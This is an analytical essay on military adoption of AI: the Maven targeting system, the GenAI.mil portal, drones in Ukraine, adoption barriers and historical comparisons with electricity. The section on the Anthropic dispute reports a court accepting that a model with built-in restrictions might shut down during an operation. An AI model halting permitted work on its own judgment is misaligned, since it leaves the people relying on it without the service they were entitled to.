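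The main product is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. A typical strike goes through it in five steps:

1. The software combines data that analysts once had to collect from separate systems. The US command for the Middle East fed it 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box around possible targets in satellite images or drone video.
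3. A person checks whether the label is right.
4. The software lists the aircraft and weapons that could strike the target, with the time, distance and fuel each would need.
5. A person chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

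The best public evidence of a gain from military AI comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, its targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of the team that found urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, and the smaller team depended on software that many others had built and maintained. But the difference in staff is about a hundredfold, so the real saving could still be large.

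Maven's operators later added Anthropic's Claude, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, so that analysts could question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Steckler reports that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once it added Claude. The figures come from an official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, who gave them to the journalist Katrina Manson, author of a book about Maven.

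Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September, Pentagon official James Mazol put the number above 100,000 and attributed the latest increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is only about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

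In March 2026, nine years after Maven began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Ethics Unwrapped's review of Manson's book, calls the military's adoption of Maven "halting", but Maven took less than half as long to win a formal decision as the tank did in the US Army. Feinberg's order did not close any unit, and what Maven has replaced so far is other software. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

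### Targets processed and wars won

In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. The 38-day average was about 340 a day, a small fraction of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. The 5,000 figure therefore describes how fast the software and its operators can prepare targets. The number of targets struck also depends on aircraft, munitions and commanders' approval.

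In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson also warned against giving AI all the credit for the strikes. Manson said that the thousand targets of the first day need not have been because of AI, although the command responsible had confirmed using a variety of AI tools. Nobody can test how the campaign would have gone without Maven, and a large air force with months to prepare could have built a long target list by older methods.

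Steckler objects more broadly that the bombing of Iran has struggled to produce a good strategic result, and compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. Every strike also counts the same in a tally. One airstrike in this war hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers, and a formal investigation is under way.

In September Stanley questioned whether American supply chains could support a campaign like the one in Iran for months or years. He said the department was good at using AI tactically but not at connecting those uses to supply and procurement. According to CSIS, government auditors had similarly reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, and was not tracking progress towards specific goals.

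### Office AI for three million people

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini, and all the services have since made it their preferred AI platform for general use. Published figures for its users vary widely:

- In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal as "used by 3 million" people, which is roughly the department's entire workforce.
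- In June, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 1.5 million daily users.
- In early July, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave a total of almost 1.7 million.
- On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, as Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported.
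- The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, quoted a still higher number.

These figures cannot all be counts of the same thing. The 1.5 million "daily" users in June were probably everyone who had ever logged in, since there were only a third as many near-daily users three months later. The two September figures also conflict, because the number of people who use a portal in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol's total matches the one from July, so it may have been out of date. The most informative figure is half a million regular users, about one in six of the workforce. Even that is a large rise from the roughly 80,000 people in the department who were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

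The portal is mainly for office work, and few of its uses threaten existing regiments or squadrons. Officials have used it to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). By April 2026 staff had created 100,000 agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task in several steps.

It is harder to tell whether the portal makes the department more productive. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, estimated that generative AI could raise output per hour of work by as much as 17 per cent. That figure is a projection based on government, academic and industry sources, published in August 2025, before the portal existed. The people they consulted rated the technology's value as high for intelligence, logistics and administration, but only moderate for combat specialties and senior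 command.

Even a chatbot for unclassified work took more than six months to go from announcement to launch. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February 2026, and it went live on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Elon Musk's Grok joined the portal the same day (Vincent, 2026).

Computing power may limit further growth. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Secret work makes the shortage worse, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres. It has asked Congress for $4.2 billion for secure computing, which Congress had not approved when Steckler published in August.

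### The "AI-first" strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". He argued that the department had to reinvent how it operates rather than just add AI to existing ways of working. By that standard the change has barely begun. Maven speeds up a process that headquarters already ran, and the portal helps staff write the same kinds of documents as before. In August Steckler found that most American military AI still consisted of narrow tools that help people process data.

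A former Chief of Naval Research made a similar complaint in 2026, arguing in DefenseScoop's *The future of war arrived. We aren’t ready* that most war plans reflect the world of five to ten years ago and treat AI and autonomous systems as additions. He now works with companies that sell such systems, so he has an interest in the argument, but 37 years in the Navy also gave him a close view of how it plans. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, though renaming an office is much easier than rewriting war plans.

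Hegseth also ordered in January that the department's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence from the court's opinion:

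- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms by 27 February.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant risk to the department's supply chain.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many built-in restrictions might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*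 (2026). Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Unlike the suppliers in the older cases, Anthropic risked losing a large customer over how that customer would use its product. Shipyards and tank factories had lobbied to keep selling theirs. The dispute's effect on the pace of adoption is uncertain. Since it began, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the Pentagon now has more suppliers. But Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, admitted that it had relied on a single AI company and could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

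The removal order also shows that the department treats software differently from tanks. The order allowed less than half the time the Marine Corps took to give up its tanks, and the people who used Claude would keep their jobs and units.

### Replicator and LUCAS

The Pentagon's efforts to buy AI-enabled machines have gone less smoothly. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

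Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a large part of the problem. The programme had no budget line of its own, because its leaders hoped to move faster by using money the services already had. The services then insisted on their usual contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft, and one office managed the Switchblade aircraft while another managed its warhead. American factories could not have produced cheap drones in bulk anyway. Units that did receive new systems got no new doctrine explaining how to use them.

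The LUCAS attack drone program went much better. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US forces were flying the drone in combat against Iran less than a year later. Its designers had copied the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia and Iran have used in large numbers, so the design had already been tested in war. No crew had to give up an aircraft to make room for it. LUCAS is good evidence that the Pentagon can get a simple new weapon into use quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly the Pentagon could replace an old one. Nobody yet knows how many drones the company can build.

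### Helicopters and drones, 2006–2025

The Army's attempt to combine helicopters with drones is a better test, because the drones could have changed what the pilots did. In 2006 the Army's Task Force ODIN in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with drones that could watch an area for hours. Colonel A. T. Ball, who commanded the brigade involved, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together. Ball was describing his own unit, and his figures don't come from a controlled trial, but other pilots were also impressed.

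The Army did not build on it for eight years. When it began pairing Apaches with Shadow drones in 2014, it wanted a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because the aircraft was familiar and could connect to the Apache. The pairing worked badly for practical reasons:

- The Shadow took a long time to launch, so it could not keep up with a helicopter crew called out at short notice.
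- It could not fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could handle.
- Pilots who were already busy had to handle faults in the link between the two aircraft.

A former operator of the Shadow drone told Steckler that infantry units had valued it for scouting, but that aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

The Army's aviation leaders did not want drones to become central. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation school said of buying more of them, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Katzenbach described a similar attitude, though by then the Army also had good technical reasons to dislike this particular drone. The Army stopped pairing it with helicopters in 2025, 19 years after the first trial in Iraq, and helicopters were still at the centre of its aviation units. Early success in the field had not changed the institution, which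 is also what Catignani and Kollars found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Ukraine's drones still have pilots

Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Pilots wearing video goggles steer most of them. According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and many need a whole crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

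AI mostly helps drones with the last part of the flight. The enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so many drones carry software that keeps them heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. One Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module of this kind for about $300. A 2025 CSIS report found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes were not very precise. By spring 2025, Ukrainian crews had flown the Bumblebee, a drone with AI guidance for the final attack, on more than 1,000 combat missions (Ruzic 2026, *Constraint Breeds Lethality*).

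A drone that follows a target is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chose the target. The need to get around jamming also does not necessarily lead to autonomy, because armies can avoid jamming without AI. Both sides now fly many drones on long fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam and which keep the pilot in control throughout.

Ukraine has removed some delays that are normal for peacetime forces. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. Senior commanders at first resisted small drones as too crude, but accepted them when units at the front needed them. Drones have mostly supplemented older weapons rather than replaced them, and Ukraine still fires millions of artillery shells a year.

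### American drone orders and uncrewed combat aircraft

The Pentagon is now trying to buy small drones in large numbers. Its Drone Dominance programme offers more than $1 billion in contracts through a series of competitions. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter won the first phase by more than ten points with a drone that a pilot steers by fibre-optic cable. The Army has also launched SkyFoundry, a partnership with industry meant to supply millions of drones within two to three years.

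That target looks ambitious. Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and most of the batteries and other parts, and American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". Training is another constraint. The Army's new course for drone operators lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps' courses last two to fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

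Large uncrewed aircraft have more room than small drones for powerful computers and sensors. One example is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft that the American company Anduril designed to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Steckler thinks the technology for such aircraft is probably within reach soon, and expects the United States to have many cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. Crews will still have to trust the aircraft beside them. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be the key to building that trust, according to Defense News. In September, Defense One reported that the Air Force was also considering uncrewed refuelling tankers.

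In the fighter design, as in the Army's pairing of helicopters and drones, the crewed aircraft keeps the leading role. That makes the design easier for pilots to accept, but weaker evidence that the Air Force is preparing to give up crewed fighters. Uncrewed tankers would threaten existing crews more directly, and Congress has just ordered the Air Force to enlarge its tanker fleet.

### Steckler's eight barriers

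Steckler's study is the most systematic account of what is slowing adoption. He interviewed people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities, and added his own experience as an Army aviation officer. He sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups and asked what would happen to each if a total war with a country as strong as China began tomorrow.

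| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Pilots who saw drones as helpers for helicopters | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator's contracts | Shrinks quickly |
| Politics | Congress protecting the Global Hawk | Among the first to go |
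| Industry | Dependence on Chinese parts | Output rises, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | Years of trials before a new aircraft can fly missions | Speeds up, but commanders still want basic reliability |
| Integration | New drones arriving without doctrine or trained units | Stays difficult |
| Human oversight | Commanders approving each strike | Faster, but does not disappear |

The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, shows how testing can delay adoption. The Navy received an urgent request in 2011, awarded a contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft a year later, but it was not ready for operations until 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. Steckler would still keep some of these checks. He criticises the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff by nearly three quarters, arguing that soldiers will not use a system they cannot trust. In 2024, during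 fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Steckler concludes that what a force has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it improvises during one. Rosen made a similar argument about twentieth-century wars, and Steckler's historical examples fit it. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production in the Second World War, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

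The study has limits as a basis for forecasting. Its list of barriers is a judgement drawn from interviews and cases, and it doesn't estimate how many years each barrier adds. Several interviewees sell drones or used to run the programmes under discussion. The claims about a total war are predictions supported mainly by Ukraine and the Second World War, and Ukraine's experience with cheap drones may not apply to aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars. The ordering of the barriers still seems right, because an emergency can remove a committee or a budget dispute within weeks but can't produce a battery factory or a trained maintenance unit that fast.

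The study also applies less well to software. Steckler accepts that tools such as Maven are easier to build and distribute, though they too need computing power, testing and users' trust.

### China and Russia

Evidence on China is thinner, because outsiders cannot see how its armed forces decide what to buy. Ruzic infers its approach from public signs. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government has permanent channels for moving commercial AI into military use. It also sets technical standards for both sectors and funds AI steadily in peace and war. In March 2026 a swarm of uncrewed boats practised patrols and interceptions off Zhuhai, in southern China. Articles in the army's newspaper in 2023 and 2025 set out a theory of "dissipative warfare", which aims to disrupt an opponent's systems faster than the opponent can respond. Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit the time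 Western forces spend on human review.

An exercise and two newspaper articles do not show how many Chinese units use AI, or whether any has given up an older platform for it. American exercises between the world wars also featured impressive new equipment years before the Army reorganised around it. China's clearest advantage is industrial. It already makes most of the world's small drones, and American forces will find it hard to match that output by decree.

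Russia has a longer combat record. Its Lancet, a loitering munition, costs $30,000 to $35,000 and uses smuggled American processors to help it find targets. Independent trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. The manufacturer collects reports from operators and can change the design within weeks. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a Gepard, the German anti-aircraft gun that Ukraine had brought back into use.

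Ruzic argues from such cases that scarcity makes armed forces adopt AI faster, because it forces them to value speed and low cost over perfection. But Russia has been fighting a large war throughout the period, while the American programmes he criticises ran mostly in peacetime, so war may explain the difference just as well as scarcity does. Ukraine, which also adapted quickly, had Western help as well as shortages. The claim that Lancets hit their targets 77.7 per cent of the time comes from Russia.

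### What Trump and Xi said about human control

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

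Even if both governments keep it, a promise like this would change little about the AI now in use, because people already approve the strikes that Maven proposes and fly nearly all the drones in Ukraine. It could matter more for weapons that choose their own targets, depending on what "involved" means. An officer who approves each attack is involved, and so, arguably, is one who launches a hundred drones into an area and lets them search. The Pentagon's rule is similarly vague. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves commanders and officials to decide what is appropriate.

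## Is AI more like a new weapon or like electricity?

Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory explains why some weapons spread faster than others, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Armed forces already use AI to sort drone video, route supplies, draft reports and steer drones through jamming, so historians can't give its adoption a single date in each force, as they can for a single-purpose weapon like the torpedo.

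The comparison matters for a forecast because electricity took much longer than most weapons to change armed forces. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. Practical electric generators were in use by the 1870s, but *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), the main study of the question, dates the spread of electricity across armed forces to the Second World War.

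### Why general-purpose technologies are slow

A general-purpose technology keeps improving and has uses in many industries, but its full benefit comes only when people change other things to suit it. The need for those changes causes most of the delay in getting that benefit. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine saved very little energy. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new factory layout. Electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

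Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but the productivity gains appeared later.

Ding and Dafoe apply this idea to armed forces, treating branches and units as economists treat industries. They expect a general-purpose technology to have three effects:

- It improves many activities at once. Computers help with targeting, supply and code-breaking, whereas an aircraft engine does little except move aircraft.
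- It raises the output of civilian industry, so the country can make more and better weapons of every kind.
- Its largest effects come late, because units need new skills, new equipment and new ways of working before they can exploit it.

Ding and Dafoe also expect armed forces to benefit most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology, since civilian firms have more uses for it and do most of the development. They disagree with Horowitz, who suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly between countries and narrow the gaps between their armed forces. They reply that having one example of a technology, such as a single dynamo, does not mean an army has adopted it widely.

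### How armed forces took up electricity

French troops used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other armies and navies soon bought them to guard harbours and forts against night attack. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of ships' guns in the early 1870s and fitted its fleet with wireless telegraphy, an early form of radio, in 1900. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian operators jammed the signals of Japanese battleships. *Engines of Power* (2021), an earlier, more detailed draft of the study, adds that the US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for its forces in 1905.

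Electricity also changed who fired the guns. Under director firing, one officer fired all of a ship's heavy guns with a single trigger, while electrical instruments sent the range from a central room to the turrets. About half of the British battle fleet had it by 1914. Electrical communications and range finders also helped make possible the Dreadnought type of battleship, with its long-range gunnery.

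Few people at the time expected these uses. Popular writers predicted electric rays that would destroy armies, and in 1911 an American magazine predicted that invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar in a war in 1950. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented or built more than 130 devices and campaigned for electricity in the Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". By one assessment, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War.

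The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for about 15 years. Senior officers opposed it because a captain at sea had been master of his ship, and radio let officials on land send him orders. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete the change.

Skilled people were scarce as well. Before that war an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts until 1898, although civilian suppliers were moving to alternating current. It gradually adopted the civilian standard because of the cost of running a separate system. Britain did not set up a corps for maintaining electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942, and three years later the corps had 158,000 members.

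Electricity's effect on war through industry is harder to measure. Electric motors helped factories to mass-produce, and American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. But American industry was also much larger to begin with and safe from bombing, so electricity explains only part of the difference.

Electricity replaced few weapons. Navies used it to improve the ships they already had, and it made the battleship more formidable for a generation. Electrification therefore has a date of first use and perhaps of changeover, but no date when the last old weapon was retired. AI could likewise prolong the life of crewed ships and aircraft, as some members of Congress now hope it will for the A-10.

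### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

The Russian armed forces had tried hard to avoid this. They paid for research, trained scientists and supported domestic firms, and their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, which its own industry could not make when the war cut off imports. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

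Russia's general poverty or a conservative officer corps might also explain this failure. To rule these out, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. It began the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best types matched foreign ones. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for the British submarines there. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea. Ding and Dafoe argue that a country that was simply backward would have failed at both technologies.

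Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote, and Russia lost access to those too when war came. Dependence on foreign industry therefore hurt both programmes, though to different degrees, which weakens the comparison. The case still gives good reason to think that a strong electrical industry helped Britain, but it can't show how much.

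### Forty years or seventy

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electrification is a single case, and other researchers have studied little that they could compare it with. A review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity, which adds to the bias towards famous weapons.

It is also hard to date when armed forces finished adopting electricity. Ding and Dafoe choose the point when a technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, which they put in the Second World War. The Royal Navy's record alone could support a date of 1914, by which time it had director firing on half its battle fleet and a patchy worldwide radio network. Ding and Dafoe's own examples of late adoption include German air force radio in 1938 and the US Army's electrically powered miniguns in the Vietnam War. But the minigun was a new weapon of the 1950s, so its date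 is weak evidence of whether the Army was slow to adopt electricity.

Their estimate for AI depends on which end point is used for electricity. They wrote that AI's gestation could last until around the 2050s if it followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Deep learning is the method behind most current AI. That date allows about 40 years, which was the delay in American factories and roughly the time from the first practical dynamos to the British fleet of 1914. Their own end point for armed forces, the Second World War, gives about 70 years and would move the date to the 2080s. They also note evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity, which would bring the date forward.

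Individual uses of electricity did not spread especially slowly. The Royal Navy went from its first wireless sets to a worldwide network in 14 years, about as long as the leading navies took to build submarine fleets. Electrification looks much slower than the submarine mainly because it consists of dozens of such changes, one after another, and is timed from the first to the last. The long delay is therefore a fair guide to how long AI will take to change armed forces as a whole, but a bad guide to how soon a particular AI tool will reach the units that want it.

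### A century of battle networks

*Information in War* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2022) examines cases closer to AI. It studies four attempts to use information technology in war: radar, the computer network that the United States built in the 1950s to direct its air defences, the "revolution in military affairs" built around precision weapons and sensors, and the worldwide network of drones and analysts that followed. The book uses these cases to write scenarios set in 2040, three of which describe ways AI could stall.

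*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023) describes the first scenario, in which officers have plenty of new ideas but the organisation stays as it was. Staffs, divisions and squadrons survive, and commanders add algorithms to old procedures. The precedent is the attempt by General Gordon Sullivan, the US Army chief of staff, to build a digital army in the early 1990s. He had to overcome entrenched interests while the Army was sending troops to Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans. The change he wanted did come, but "it took another generation".

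*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023) describes the reverse, in which the services create new units and Congress pays for them, but officers use the technology to fight as they always have. The precedent is French radar between the world wars. Britain linked its radar stations to a system for directing fighters. French researchers such as Pierre David also made early progress, but France never settled on one line of development or fitted radar into its ideas about air defence, and skilled people left for private firms. Jensen and colleagues think this path is less likely than the first.

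*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023) describes a fictional military in which neither ideas nor organisation change. Its general has watched years of trials with fragile tablets and cheap drones, and has seen a marine fool an automated sentry by holding a tortoise shell in front of his face. Jensen and colleagues argue that this bleak outcome is plausible because the history of military information technology contains more failures than successes. Between the wars, for example, several countries spent money on death rays for every radar network that worked.

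Jensen and colleagues present the scenarios as warnings and give no probabilities, though they call one less likely than another. As a review from Air University Press points out, most of the cases concern innovations made before a war, so they may overstate the delay for a force that is already fighting.

Their test for real change is whether a force is building entirely new formations and rewriting its most basic manuals, or only writing about new software. The test is useful because an outsider can apply it. Ukraine's drone branch meets the first condition by being a new formation. The US Marine Corps' planned robotics companies are a small start, and Maven does not count because it went into existing headquarters.

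### Reasons to expect AI to go faster

Much military AI is software that, like a new rifle, goes to existing units and threatens no branch. But captains resisted radio because it weakened their authority, even though it didn't take away their ships. Decision-support software could have a similar effect. A general who sees the same targets as a battalion commander can overrule the commander more easily, and a staff officer whose job was to gather the data may have less to do. Software that nobody objects to can spread very fast, but often because it doesn't change how a force works.

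AI also reaches soldiers through civilian life. Generative AI has reached mass use faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Recruits arrive knowing how to use it, and a defence ministry can buy a finished product instead of inventing one. That puts countries with a strong AI industry or a friendly supplier, at least, in a very different position from Russia in 1914. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, warns against reading too much into commercial success. A company can use AI on clean, plentiful data, and a mistake loses it time or money. On a battlefield the data are messy or missing, and an enemy is trying to deceive the system. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, now works for a group that advocates responsible AI. Civilian demand can also draw talent away from the armed forces, as it did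 with electricians.

AI is getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, 54 times faster than electricity became cheaper in the century to 1973. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the figure on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, where costs have dropped about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. On one test, a set of PhD-level science questions, a model could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later another could do so for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

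Other estimates are lower and vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and co-authors, found that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell more than 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. According to Gundlach and co-authors, the cost of running the best models has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and do more reasoning for each answer. A force that accepts last year's ability therefore saves a great deal, while one that insists on matching its strongest rival may save nothing.

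Cheaper computing also leaves most of a military system's cost unchanged. An aircraft still needs an engine, and someone still has to connect the model to secret networks, test it and train the people who use it. The price of electricity fell for decades before factories reorganised to take advantage of it. Falling computing costs matter most for small drones, because a model that needs less computing can run on a chip the drone can carry.

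The best reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of adopting it. AI models can write the code that links two old databases, translate manuals, draft training courses and run thousands of simulated trials. The need for this kind of complementary work slowed the adoption of earlier general-purpose technologies. How much of it AI can do is uncertain. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest then available to the public, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Such results change quickly, and AI's lack of authority will probably be a longer-lasting limit. A model can draft a plan to merge two squadrons, but a general has to order the merger and Congress may forbid it.

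Finally, fear of rivals may push governments to adopt AI sooner. In the cross-country data, countries at war or with well-armed neighbours tended to adopt earlier, and the United States and China each watch the other's AI closely. But the great powers were slow to electrify even during an intense naval arms race, and France was slow with radar in the 1930s despite strong reasons to hurry. Fear seems to speed adoption most when leaders already know what they want to buy.

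### Reasons to expect AI to go slower

Of the obstacles to adopting AI, trust is the one that mattered least for electricity, because a sailor could see whether a searchlight lit the harbour. Plummer points out that large language models confidently state false things and that simple camouflage can defeat image-recognition software. In one test, marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon system, and its sensors missed them. Newer models will fix some of these failures, but enemies will keep looking for others, so success in exercises is less reassuring for AI than it was for electric light.

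Testing takes longer for the same reason. Plummer wants an independent team to try to break every AI system before it is used in any part of a strike. A new rifle needs such trials once, but a model that is updated every few months may need them after each update. Skipping the trials is also risky. Ding has studied military accidents involving software, including the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missiles hitting friendly aircraft in 2003 and the collision of the warship McCain in 2017. Ding traces such accidents partly to design decisions made long before, when contractors wrote the software with little advice from the people who would use it. One bad accident could set back a whole class of AI systems, so careful testing may prove faster.

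Data and secrecy cause armed forces problems that civilian users hardly notice. Jensen and colleagues list old contracts and legal restrictions that prevent services from sharing data, battlefield radio links too slow to carry it, and the need to photograph enemy vehicles from every angle and in all weathers to train recognition software. Plummer adds that much of the Pentagon's computing consists of separate service networks and mainframes dating from the 1970s, which cannot safely run advanced models. Money can replace old computers, and a war supplies many images of enemy vehicles, as Ukraine has found. In peacetime, removing these obstacles is mostly dull, expensive work that few members of Congress champion.

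The law restricts autonomous weapons more than other military uses of AI, and it places few limits on software for supply or paperwork. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and someone must answer for an unlawful strike, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible when no person chose the target. Telephones raised no such question. The law may slow autonomous weapons less than it first appears, because the Pentagon's rule on human judgment leaves so much to commanders.

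### Revolution or addition

Plummer recommends that armed forces use AI now where it works and put off any redesign of the force. Public debate about military AI tends to present two positions: either AI is transforming war and the armed forces must reorganise around it at once, or it is a helpful addition to intelligence, supply and office work and the existing force can stay as it is. Plummer calls this framing "utterly binary" and unhelpful.

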